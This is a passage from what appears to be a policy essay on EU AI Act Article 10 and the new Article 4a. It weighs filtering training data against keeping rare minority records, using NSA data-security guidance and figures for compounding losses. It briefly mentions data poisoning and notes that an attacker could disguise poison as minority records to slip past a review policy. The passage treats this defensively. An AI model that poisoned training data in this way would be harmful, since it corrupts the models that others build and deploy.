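To check whether a filter deletes more records from one ethnic group, a developer has to know people's ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The amendment adds Article 4a, which allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects people's privacy, but a developer who filters new data a year later may have to collect the information again.

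### When representative and clean data conflict

Article 10 is consistent on paper, because a rare but correct record isn't an error and the duty to remove errors gives no reason to delete it. The conflict arises in practice because filters can't reliably tell rare, correct records from errors. In the first example, a developer who wanted cleaner data removed 90% of the poison and about a quarter of the minority group's share of the genuine data. The article's qualifications leave room for judgement about trading representativeness against freedom from errors, but they don't specify how much of one a developer may give up for the other.

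The NSA's guidance hardly addresses the conflict between removing outliers and keeping rare cases. It recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training, and says that reducing the effect of outliers helps models learn from "high-quality, representative datasets". This is true if the outliers are mistakes or poison, but removing rare cases makes the data less representative. A later part of the guidance recommends representative data and attention to edge cases, but doesn't mention that the filter may have removed those cases.

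The guidance also recommends cleaning the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. If a developer filters the already filtered data each time, the losses compound. A group of 2,000 records that loses 30% each round shrinks to 1,400, then 980, then 686. Starting from the original data each time avoids this, so the developer should store the removed records securely unless there is a legal reason to erase them.

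As a practical compromise, the developer could automatically delete flagged records from large, well-covered groups, whose loss would do less harm, and send the rest to reviewers. In the first example, that means reviewing 600 minority records instead of 5,000. An attacker who learned of the policy might disguise poison as minority records, so the policy works only if the reviewers can recognise poison or trace where each record came from. If they can do neither, the developer should look for replacements for the deleted records, which would also help close the kind of data gap that Article 10 requires developers to identify.
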